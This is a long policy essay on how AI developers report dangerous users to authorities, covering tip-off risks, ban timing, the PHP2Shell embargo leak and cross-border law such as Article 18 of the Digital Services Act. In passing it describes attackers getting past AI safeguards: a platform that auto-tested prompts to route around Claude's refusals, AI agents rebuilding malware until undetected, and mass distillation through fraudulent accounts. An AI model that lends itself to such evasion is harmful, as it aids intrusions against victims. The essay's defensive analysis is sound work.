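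Banks can't legally avoid reporting by searching less, because the law requires them to monitor transactions. The 19 banks in one industry survey employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion to comply with these rules. Copying this for chatbots would be expensive, and in the United States it might be unconstitutional. It would be cheaper to make AI companies publish what share of conversations they scan and how many flagged cases a person reads, so that outsiders could see whether the companies searched less once a reporting duty began.

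### What carries over to AI

AI companies have a poor record with the reports they already have to make. NCMEC's 2025 list has 12 companies whose reports mostly lacked a usable location. Four are AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI. NCMEC found that more than 90% of X.AI's reports were originally of no practical use. After NCMEC raised the problem with X Corp., an affiliated company, X.AI resubmitted all of them with more information about the users. NCMEC says that X.AI and Amazon have improved further in 2026.

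A law on AI misuse should specify what a report must contain. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* says child abuse reports are most useful when they give the suspect's details and location, any information about the victim, the time, and the file or chat itself. A report of planned violence would need the same things, along with the reviewer's reasons for thinking the user meant it. Platform staff disagree about sharing such opinions. Some fear that a mistaken opinion will damage a prosecution, but overworked officers want to know what the reviewer thinks. Grossman and colleagues liked one platform's solution of giving its assessment and repeatedly saying that the police should verify it.

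Before legislators require companies to send reports, they should also pay for the people who will read them. If a duty to report violent conversations produced only a tenth as many reports as OpenAI already makes about child exploitation, OpenAI alone would send more than 12,000 every six months. Some would probably go to the same officers who can't keep up with the CyberTipline.

The figures for arrests and follow-up inquiries are harder to apply to chatbots. Most violent conversations are not evidence of a crime, so a similar reporting duty for chatbots could produce an even smaller share of useful reports. That share might still be acceptable if some reports prevented massacres.

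### What a trial would need to measure

A government that trialled a reporting duty could not judge it by counting attacks. Suppose a country has 30 mass attacks a year and the duty would prevent 10% of them. That would save many lives, but the yearly number of attacks varies by about five or six by chance. Researchers would need roughly 25 years of data from before the duty and 25 years from after it to distinguish a fall of three attacks a year from chance.

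They would have to measure things that change sooner, and begin before the duty takes effect so that they have a baseline.

| What to measure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What the police found in each case, including nothing | Neither banks nor online platforms routinely learn this |
| How long each report waited and how many nobody opened | A low success rate may mean weak reports or too few officers |
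| How many conversations the company scanned, and how many a person read | A fall would suggest that the company was looking less |
| How many users the company banned or refused to serve | Companies may avoid reports by dropping risky customers |
| How often users mention violent or suicidal thoughts | Edwards's explanation depends on people avoiding help |
| Arrests, injuries and complaints among people who turned out to be harmless | Counting only successes would hide the harm of mistakes |

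A regulator could also test a lower referral threshold without ignoring any credible threat. Companies would keep referring every case they refer now, and would also send a randomly chosen half of the cases just below the threshold to trained threat assessors. After a few years, researchers could compare police and hospital records for the two halves. Serious violence might be too rare to show a difference, but arrests for weapons offences, emergency psychiatric admissions and later threats would be more common. If the two groups fared equally well, the regulator would have a good reason to leave the threshold where it was.

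## Whether a notification warns the attacker

An American bank that files a suspicious activity report may not tell the customer, or reveal anything that would let the customer work it out. This rule against tipping off exists because a suspect who learns that someone has noticed or reported them can delete evidence, warn accomplices or bring an attack forward. No similar rule appears to bind an AI developer that refers a user to the police on its own initiative, so the developer has to decide what to reveal and when.

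### How attackers find out

The first thing an attacker notices is often that his account has stopped working. He learns less from this than one might expect, because developers ban so many people. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned roughly 1,700 bans. A banned attacker can't tell whether an investigator read his messages or an automated system flagged his payment card, or whether the police are involved. To avoid revealing a referral, the developer should use the same wording for a ban whether or not it has made one.

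Attackers also learn from refusals. The covert biology platform that Anthropic investigated had an automated test for new code. The test gave the platform prompts that Claude normally rejects, and failed if any reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. The platform's developers could therefore work around Claude's safeguards without knowing whether anyone was investigating them.

A company may also tell a user that it has given data to a government. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over content from 84 accounts in response to legal process, and its policy on such requests covers when to notify users. A suspect is more likely to learn of a referral through a police visit or a leak than from the company.

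Anyone who receives a warning can alert the attacker by acting on it. An intruder will notice if a company resets every password at three in the morning. The intruder may also read the warning itself. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components, so a developer should telephone such a victim rather than send an email the attacker might read.

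Public reports can alert attackers quickly. The same Russian group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuild it until none did. Publishing a file's hash could trigger a rebuild before many defenders had loaded the hash into their software, although they could still use it to search old records.

### Banning the attacker or watching him

Police sometimes want a suspect to keep using a service so that they can find out who else is involved. Under FinCEN guidance, an agency can ask a bank in writing to keep an account open for up to six months, and can then ask again. The bank decides whether to agree.

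An AI developer has a much weaker case for waiting, because its model may be doing the attacker's work. Some of the break-ins in Anthropic's report took only two or three hours, so a developer that watched such an attacker for a day could help them break into several more companies.

A developer that bans the attacker can keep the logs it already has, but it loses whatever he would have typed next, which might have revealed his next target or included a message from an accomplice.

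In the biology case, Anthropic learned that the chikungunya research had gone beyond a funding proposal after the operator got back onto Claude. But the operator also benefited, because Claude gave editorial help with the results of that research. Anthropic does not say that it left any accounts open on purpose, and it was still banning those it found.

If an attacker has several accounts, closing only some of them can be the worst choice. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. The move may have helped investigators connect the two pools, but it also let the copying continue. A developer can reasonably spend an hour looking for linked accounts so that it can close them together, but it should not spend a week on the search while an intrusion is under way.

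Developers can also stop the harmful help without closing the account. The model could refuse to run commands against a victim's network but still answer ordinary questions, or the service could return the error message that users see during an outage. An attacker might take a few minutes to realise that the outage affected only him, and neither method will fool a careful group for long.

Watching is easier to defend when a user is talking about a shooting. He can usually get a gun without a chatbot's help, so the conversation may be more useful to the police as evidence than it is to him. If the model reliably refuses to give tactical advice, leaving the account open for a few hours while officers look for him could be safer than banning him. A developer should check those refusals before relying on them, given what ChatGPT reportedly told Van Rootselaar.

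### How other fields delay notice

Bank reports stay secret indefinitely, so a customer whom a bank reported by mistake may never find out. Regulators also expect banks to keep confidential any document stating that they did not file a report. If AI developers had to follow the same rule, OpenAI might have been unable to tell the public that it had considered calling the police about Van Rootselaar and decided against it.

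The standard for court-ordered secrecy offers a better model. An American judge can forbid a provider covered by the Stored Communications Act to tell a user about a warrant, subpoena or court order only if the judge has reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, cause the suspect to flee, lead to the destruction of evidence or the intimidation of witnesses, or otherwise seriously harm the case. These orders apply to legal process, so they do not cover referrals that a company decides to make on its own.

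Listed companies follow a stricter timetable. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires them to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The Attorney General can delay disclosure by up to 30 days if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and then by another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final 60 days on national security grounds.

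AT&T was an early user of this kind of delay. In April 2024 it learned that hackers had taken call and text records covering nearly all its mobile customers. It needed the Justice Department's approval to delay disclosure, which it received in May and again in June. AT&T told the public on 12 July, almost three months after it learned of the theft.

### The PHP leak of October 2026

An embargo is an agreement to keep a software flaw secret until a fix is ready. In October 2026, an embargo failed for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. The security firm Calif reported them on 11 August (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). PHP's developers planned to release the fix on Thursday 22 October, and close to 100 software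 vendors were preparing for that date.

*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) recounts how the secret leaked in several places on 20 October. A user of the forum Hacker News posted about the flaws, and screenshots spread after the post came down. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reported that the user had not known about the restrictions. The security firm Calif mistakenly published a video of a working attack, and another firm, watchTowr, then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP brought the release forward to 14:00 UTC on 21 October.

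Even then, one recipient, the secure software distributor Chainguard, did not wait and published fixed versions at 07:41 that morning. Attackers could study these to work out the flaws while everyone else was still waiting. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reports that Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, explained the early release by saying that other vendors had confirmed real attacks. Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation replied that they had seen only people probing and trying to break in.

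It is hard to tell how much the leak helped attackers. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, before the public leak, and reports that mass activity began shortly after the official release. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) reports that the first suspicious request reached OffSeq's decoy servers about 16 hours before the fix. But the decoys could record only attempts, and the PHP Foundation had found no working exploit by the release. This is consistent with many people trying early and failing.

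The leak also misled defenders. According to Daubois, the most widely repeated advice was to turn off a setting that affected only one of the two flaws. Someone who followed it might have thought their server was safe.

The more people a developer tells about an attacker, the more likely it is that someone leaks the information. If each of 100 recipients independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. With five recipients, it is about 5%. A warning about one intruder may need to reach only a handful of people at first, whereas a software embargo has to include many because everyone has to install the fix.

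Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that PHP's developers had also reserved the right to release the patch early if details became public or evidence of attacks appeared. That was sensible, but Lorenc and Adermann still disagreed about what counted as an attack. An agreement to delay notice should define terms like "attack" and name the person who decides.

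### An intrusion hour by hour

Suppose at 02:00 a developer's software flags an account that is using a model to move through the network of Calder Freight, a fictional haulage company. The intruder has a working password and has started to copy customer records, but nobody's life is at risk.

| Time | What the developer does | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Saves the logs | The user or a routine deletion could remove them |
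| 02:20 | Confirms the intrusion, finds two linked accounts and returns error messages to all three | This stops the model's help without announcing a ban |
| 02:25 | Telephones Calder's security staff | The intruder may be reading their email |
| 02:45 | Closes all three accounts, whether or not Calder has answered | The intruder will soon see through the errors |
| 03:15 | Tells the police | They may need to preserve records held by other companies |
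| 04:00 | Warns a few other developers | The intruder may already be trying their models |
| 17:00 | Checks that Calder has shut him out, then shares indicators more widely | A leak can now do less damage |
| Within the legal deadline | Reports to any regulator that requires it | The regulator is unlikely to stop this attack |
| Four weeks later | Publishes an account, unless an outside authority has approved a delay | Calder has had time to repair its systems |

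If Calder answers at 02:30, its staff can disable the stolen password just as the developer closes the accounts. If nobody answers and the developer closes them anyway, the intruder will know that someone has noticed him while he still has the password. He might delete files in revenge or to hide his tracks. Closing the accounts carries that risk, but if they stayed open he could do the same damage faster with the model's help.

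The order changes when people could die.

| | Intruder inside a hospital | User planning a shooting |
|---|---|---|
| First | Hospital and police, by separate calls at the same time | Police |
| Next | Close the accounts, timed with the hospital if it can act within minutes | Anyone he has threatened, usually through the police |
| Then | Other developers and defenders of similar hospitals | Close the account once the police have found him, or after a few hours |
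| Regulator | As soon as staff are free, or sooner if it can help | When the law requires it |
| Public | Immediately, if patients need to go elsewhere | Usually after an arrest, unless the police need help finding him |

In the hospital case, the developer should still stop the model's help immediately. But an intruder who notices might start encrypting the hospital's files, so staff need a chance to disconnect important equipment before he does. Patient safety also matters more than avoiding a tip-off. If the emergency department can't admit anyone, ambulance crews need to know, even if the intruder finds out too.

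### Secrecy that protects the company

A company can always hide a slow response or a broken safeguard by saying that an investigation is still going on, and the victims may not know enough to object. Governments have overused secrecy too. When Microsoft sued the Justice Department in 2016, it said that it had received 2,576 legal demands over 18 months that it had to keep secret, and that in 1,752 cases the secrecy had no fixed end date.

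Secrecy can also delay repairs. A 2024 security audit found one of the PHP flaws, and the developers then repeatedly started and abandoned work on a fix. According to Greig, they feared breaking other software and did not know at the time that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. They may have had good reasons, but almost nobody outside the project could press them to decide.

Expiry dates and outside approval would answer much of this objection. The year after Microsoft sued, the Justice Department told prosecutors to limit most secrecy orders to one year. Similarly, if British authorities refuse a bank's request for consent to make a suspicious payment, they normally have 31 days to act before the bank can go ahead, and they need a court's permission to extend that period.

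A law could let an AI developer delay a public report for 30 days on its own authority. Any longer delay would need a written request from the police and approval from a judge or regulator, with a fixed end date. The developer would have to give the regulator a confidential record of the incident at the start, so that it could not later invent a reason for its silence. The delay should not apply to warning a company that an intruder has breached, unless investigators suspect someone inside that company.

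Outside approval is not enough on its own, because a judge who hears only from the police may approve almost every request for a delay. Publishing the number and length of delays would help outsiders notice this, but only if the figures are precise. American law makes OpenAI report national security demands in broad ranges. For the second half of 2025 it reported between 0 and 249, so a reader can't tell whether it received any.

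### What attackers do after a ban

Most public evidence on this is about persistent attackers. Anthropic describes a propagandist in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts. Anthropic also found an operation in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip about banned users returning to ChatGPT. Researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy one Claude model's hacking abilities and switched to models whose safeguards they thought were weaker. Attackers who gave up after one ban would be unlikely to appear in a report of notable cases.

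Developers could follow every account they ban for serious misuse over a fixed period. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) already classifies 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity by the techniques their users tried. Researchers could look for the same people 7, 30 and 90 days after the ban, on Claude and on other companies' services, and record whether they had changed their methods. They would miss some who returned under a convincing new identity, so their count would be a minimum.

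They would also need to know what happened to the victims. For each intrusion, they could compare when the account was banned with when the target was warned, and check whether the intruder deleted files, copied data faster or left. Police records could show whether suspects destroyed evidence after losing their accounts. If damage often rose sharply when a ban came before the warning, developers would have good reason to wait a few minutes for the target to answer before banning the account.

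A developer could also randomly vary the wording of ban notices for minor misuse, such as spam, and count how many users return. If 30% returned after a detailed explanation and 20% after a vague one, about 300 accounts in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. Spammers may respond differently from spies, so the companies would still need the records from serious cases.

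## Which country's authorities should be told

An AI company in California may discover that a user in Portugal wants to kill someone in Canada, and the conversation may be on a server in Ireland. Canadian police could protect the intended victim, Portuguese police could find the user, and Irish police could probably do little except pass the report on. The FBI may know nothing about either person, but under American law it is the safest of the four for the company to tell.

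The company may also be wrong about where the user is. A virtual private network (VPN) makes someone's traffic appear to come from another country. People in China and Russia usually need one to use ChatGPT or Claude, because neither service is officially available there. A payment card, a phone number or a remark about a local school may be better evidence than a network address.

OpenAI has promised to "notify law enforcement" of an imminent and credible risk, but it doesn't specify which country's. American companies seem to tell American authorities first. OpenAI's warning about the Brazilian farmer and Anthropic's about the man in South Korea both went through the FBI.

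### What American companies may tell foreign police

The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act lets a company give messages to a "governmental entity", which the U.S. Code defines as a department or agency of the United States, a state or a political subdivision of a state. If the Act covers chatbots, a developer that learns of a planned murder in Lyon can send the messages to the FBI or a sheriff in Ohio, but not to the police in Lyon.

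A court would find it hard to interpret the exception more broadly. Until 2006 it referred to a "Federal, State, or local governmental entity". According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, Congress then removed those three adjectives and added the present definition, which covers the same bodies.

The rule for names, email addresses and other account records is looser. A company may give these to anyone except a "governmental entity", which the Act defines in a way that leaves out foreign police. The law firm ZwillGen confirms that American companies may give such records to foreign governments. A company could therefore give a user's name to the police in Lyon without an emergency, but could give it to the FBI only in an emergency or on some other legal ground. But the company could not properly explain why it was sending the name, because the stricter rule for the contents of messages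 also covers their substance or meaning.

| Who receives the information | Messages | Name, email and network addresses |
|---|---|---|
| American police | Yes, in an emergency or with suitable legal process | Yes, in an emergency or with legal process |
| Foreign police without an order | No | Yes |
| Foreign police with an order under a CLOUD Act agreement | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign police using a mutual legal assistance treaty | Yes, through American legal process | Yes, through American legal process |

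A company that wants to call Lyon directly could argue that the user consented through its privacy policy, or that the Act doesn't apply to chatbots. An exception in *section 2702* of the U.S. Code also lets a provider tell a "law enforcement agency" about messages it obtained inadvertently that appear to concern a crime. That term might include foreign police, but a company that scans chats for threats does not find them inadvertently. In an emergency, it would be simpler to call the FBI and ask it to call Lyon.

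### Treaties and CLOUD Act agreements

Foreign police who want messages from an American company have traditionally used a mutual legal assistance treaty. Their government asks the US Justice Department, which obtains the data through an American court. ZwillGen points out that this gives the user protections comparable to those of the Fourth Amendment. But in 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that requests took about ten months on average.

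The CLOUD Act of 2018 created a faster route by allowing the United States to sign agreements that let a partner country's authorities send orders directly to American companies. Britain and Australia have such agreements. Before one takes effect, the Attorney General must certify that the partner's law protects privacy and civil liberties, taking into account whether the country respects human rights, including the prohibition of torture. The partner may not use its orders to infringe freedom of speech.

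Neither route helps much with a referral, because both begin with a request from the foreign authority, and police can't ask about a user they have never heard of. They become useful once police have been warned. After a warning from the FBI, for example, British police could order the company to hand over the rest of the conversation without waiting months.

### European privacy law

OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish subsidiary, while most other users, including those in Canada and Britain, are customers of its American company, according to its policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026).

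The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets a company use personal data when necessary to protect someone's life. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a social network could not rely on this ground in a purely abstract and preventive way. The court also held that helping the police detect crime is not, in principle, one of a company's own legitimate interests, although a company may share data when the law obliges it to. A company can therefore justify a warning about one specific threat fairly easily, but would find it harder to justify permanently reviewing chats for the police unless a law required the reports.

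Sending the data outside Europe needs a further justification. The GDPR has an exception for transfers that protect someone's life, but only if the person the data describes is physically or legally unable to consent. That fits an unconscious patient better than someone planning a murder, who is able to consent. Another exception covers important public interests recognised in European or national law, and preventing a killing should qualify. A European subsidiary can avoid most of this problem by telling police within the EU, who have their own arrangements for contacting other countries.

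### Article 18 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires some warnings and specifies which country's authorities must receive them. Article 18 (*Notification of suspicions of criminal offences*) applies when a hosting service becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The company must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has.

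A member state is "concerned" if the suspected crime is taking place there, or if the suspect or the victim lives or is located there. A threat by a user in Portugal against someone in Spain would therefore concern both countries. If the company can't identify the state with reasonable certainty, it must tell the authorities in the state where it is established or has its legal representative, Europol (the EU's police agency), or both. This rule is sensible for a user behind a VPN, because the company doesn't have to locate him before reporting.

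Article 18 requires only suspicion, not imminent danger, so its threshold is lower than OpenAI's. It might have covered Van Rootselaar's first account if she had lived in France. But the company has to suspect an actual crime, and if a user describes everything as hypothetical, the company has a reason to say it didn't suspect one.

The European Commission consulted companies and police about Article 18 of the Digital Services Act from November 2025 to January 2026. One aim, according to its *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation* (2026), was to gather good practice on identifying the right member state. BSA, the software industry's trade group, complained in *Targeted consultation Article 18 DSA* (2026) that companies would have to learn the criminal law of all 27 member states. It asked which authority to notify in a cross-border case, whether the duty covers harm that happened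 months ago, and whether companies must search for threats. They probably don't have to search, since another article of the Act rules out any general obligation to monitor.

Countries already handle these reports differently. Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, runs a portal for them and asks for details such as the user's network address, port number and time of upload. It tells companies that suicide is not a crime in Germany and so falls outside the reporting duty there, although they may still report it. In an emergency, companies should call 110 instead of using the portal. An American reviewer needs to know all this before a threat appears, as well as how to reach a German emergency line from abroad.

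### Whether Article 18 covers chatbots

Article 18 binds only hosting services, which store information that users provide and ask them to store. Philipp Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that large generative models fall outside this definition because the model, not the user, writes the text. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, reply that users do write the prompts, and that they implicitly ask for storage because they expect to return to old conversations. Their reply seems the better argument here, since a threat to someone's life will usually be in the prompt. The storage argument is weaker for temporary chats, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days although the user has chosen not to save them.

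On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. That didn't settle whether ChatGPT is a hosting service, because the Act doesn't clearly classify search engines as such. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and that most people use it for more than searching the web. The extra duties that come with designation start in January 2027. The Article 18 duty doesn't depend on designation, so it already applies if ChatGPT's chat history is a hosting service.

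OpenAI's reports don't make clear whether the company considers its chat interface a hosting service. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the interface among the services it covers, and describes how the company handles notices of illegal content under Article 16, which binds only hosting services. But OpenAI may accept that label only for its public catalogue of custom chatbots and its developer forum. The letter doesn't mention Article 18. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that about 185.6 million people in the EU used ChatGPT's search features in an average month up to September 2026, so the Commission should say plainly whether Article 18 covers their conversations.

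Even if it does, the article names only EU authorities. If a user in Portugal threatened someone in Canada, OpenAI would have to tell the Portuguese police, who could warn Canada. If an American threatened someone in Portugal, the duty might not apply, because the Act regulates services offered to people in the EU.

### Conflicting duties

A company bound by Article 18 must give European police all the relevant information, but the Stored Communications Act may forbid it from handing over the messages. OpenAI has an Irish subsidiary, which reduces this problem but may not remove it, because the American parent may hold the data. BSA raised a similar conflict over child sexual abuse material, which American companies may not be allowed to share with foreign authorities.

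The conflict now also affects police requests. The EU's e-Evidence rules, which took effect on 18 August 2026, let authorities in one member state demand data directly from a provider in another. The provider normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency, according to DCU's *The e-Evidence Package*. *The EU’s e-Evidence Package Takes Effect Today*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, warns that American companies could face a European order to produce messages that American law bans them from disclosing.

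Such cases could be common. Eurojust's *Factsheet on the Status of Electronic Evidence* (2025) counted 28,608 emergency requests from the EU to eight online companies in 2024, up from 2,657 in 2018. The eight did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, but European police who ask Google for data in an emergency will presumably ask AI companies too.

### When a government is part of the danger

Some police forces may be helping with the attack. In February 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement (Reuters, *From dating scams to fake lawyers*, 2026). A report to the Chinese police could have reached the people behind those accounts. If the developer suspects that a government is involved, it should tell the target and the authorities in the target's country. It shouldn't need proof, which it will seldom have. If the suspicion is wrong, the target's government can still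 ask the other country for help later.

The attacker could also work for the developer's own government. An American company might find a US agency using its model to break into a European telephone network. The FBI might do nothing, and secrecy laws might stop the company from warning the Europeans. The problem is easier to solve when the attacker works for a local government. If a town policeman uses a chatbot to plan an attack on his ex-wife, the company can call the state police or the FBI instead of his own department.

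Some governments label dissent as terrorism. In 2024 Russia added what it calls the "international LGBT movement" to its official list of terrorists and extremists. A developer that relied on Russia's definition of terrorism could end up reporting the organiser of a support group. Such a report could lead to a prison sentence. In 2004 Yahoo's Chinese business gave the authorities information that helped them identify Shi Tao, a journalist who had emailed a foreign website about the government's instructions to the press. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

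A developer can avoid most of these mistakes by ignoring the government's label and checking whether the messages describe violence that would also be a serious crime in the developer's home country. Extradition treaties often have a similar requirement, called dual criminality. This test doesn't protect everyone, because a repressive government could use a real threat as an excuse to arrest the user's friends. The developer should therefore send only the names and conversations that concern the attack.

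The hardest case is a credible plan to bomb a market in a country whose police torture suspects. Dozens of people could die if the developer says nothing, but if it identifies the user, the police could torture him even though he may have been writing fiction. The UN Convention against Torture forbids governments from sending a person to a country where he would be in danger of torture, but it doesn't prohibit a company from giving that country's police his name.

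Courts have started to apply similar reasoning to information. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the British government had broken data protection law by giving American prosecutors evidence about El Shafee Elsheikh, a suspected Islamic State militant, without a promise that he would not be executed. The United States later gave the promise. A European developer could therefore face this problem even when it calls the FBI.

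A company has little power to obtain such a promise, but its government may have more, which is a good reason to report these cases to the authorities at home. If there is no time for that, the company could withhold the user's name and give the foreign police only the place and time of the attack, so that they can clear the market. The police might still arrest the wrong people, but telling them is better than letting the bomb go off.

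OpenAI's policy doesn't resolve the dilemma. OpenAI says it will comply with legal process only if doing so is consistent with international human rights norms, but it doesn't expressly apply that condition to emergency disclosures, when a company has the least time to think about what the police may do.

### Choosing whom to call

| Route | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's home police | American law clearly allows it in an emergency, and the government can seek promises before sharing a name | It adds a step, and the home government may delay or misuse the report |
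| Police where the target is | They can protect people even if nobody can find the user | They may have no power to question him |
| Police where the user is | They can find him and may know his history | They may be abusive, or the user's location may be false |
| International police body | One contact can reach many countries | Its staff can't knock on a door |

Among international bodies, Europol is more useful than Interpol. Since 2022 it has had wider powers to receive personal data directly from companies and work out which member states need it. Interpol has 196 member countries, and some governments have used its wanted notices to pursue their critics, even though its constitution forbids political cases. Interpol could help a company find the right police force, but it shouldn't automatically send the user's name to every member.

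For an American developer, the best default is to call the FBI and ask it to warn the country where people are in danger. At first, that country matters more than the user's, because its police can protect the target without knowing who the user is. The police in the user's country should also be told, unless the developer has reason to distrust them. If a company's network has been breached, the developer can warn the company directly, whatever country it is in.

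### Direct lines to foreign police

Canada got a shorter route after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. O'Leary, at the request of Canadian ministers, promised in her letter of 26 February to establish direct points of contact with Canadian police. Diab writes that Altman gave assurances in early March about a direct line to the RCMP.

A direct line can save hours, and it takes the warning to officers who may already know the user. It also helps both sides confirm whom they are talking to. In 2021, Apple and Meta gave customer data to hackers who sent forged police emergency requests, Bloomberg reported in 2022. A phone number agreed in advance would make such impersonation harder.

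But an agreed telephone number doesn't change what the Stored Communications Act allows. O'Leary doesn't explain in the letter how OpenAI would lawfully send a Canadian user's messages straight to the RCMP. OpenAI could send the user's name directly and the messages through the FBI, or it could send both directly if it concludes that the Act doesn't cover ChatGPT.

Contact with the police also doesn't give the rest of the government access to a company's records. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province sued in California because that is where OpenAI decided not to report. OpenAI wants the victims' cases heard in British Columbia, partly because they involve the local police. This also suggests that the RCMP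 was the right force to call.

Diab wants Canadian governments to negotiate similar arrangements with other AI companies. Canada got its promise after eight deaths and a meeting with several ministers. A small country may have less influence, so neighbouring countries could share one contact, as EU members can through Europol.

### Sharing between regulators

Governments could also share developers' reports of failed safeguards with each other. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in countries that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. Under such an agreement, an American regulator could learn of an incident that a developer had to report in Europe but not in California. Arnold and Llerena think the United States and its close allies should build a system for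 sharing these reports despite the initial cost, and suggest Britain's AI Security Institute as another source of expertise.

This would suit a report about a new way around a model's safeguards, since such a report doesn't need to name a user. It would be too slow for a planned shooting, and the article concerns regulators, not police. Countries should also share information in both directions. California's law lets state officials share incident reports with the federal government but doesn't list foreign regulators, so federal officials would probably have to pass the reports on to them.

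### Rules that would resolve the conflicts

Congress could do the most with a small change that lets companies give users' messages to foreign police in an emergency, but only in countries on an approved list. The list could start with countries that have CLOUD Act agreements, because the Attorney General has already examined their human rights records. Congress could also require an emergency before a company volunteers a user's name to foreign police, which the present law does not.

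The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Digital Evidence in Europe* urges the United States and the EU to restart talks on a CLOUD Act agreement. The two sides could use the talks to agree on rules for voluntary warnings as well as orders. Without those rules, an American company could still be unable to send Lyon the messages that Article 18 requires it to report.

The Commission could publish one list of emergency contacts for all 27 member states, and state which crimes Article 18 covers and whether it applies to stored chats. It should also say what a company must do if the member state concerned may itself be involved in the attack, since the article has no exception for that case.

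In the meantime, developers could publish the order in which they contact authorities, when they would leave a government out, and how many referrals each country receives. They could omit countries with very few referrals from the public figures, so that a suspect there can't work out that he was reported.
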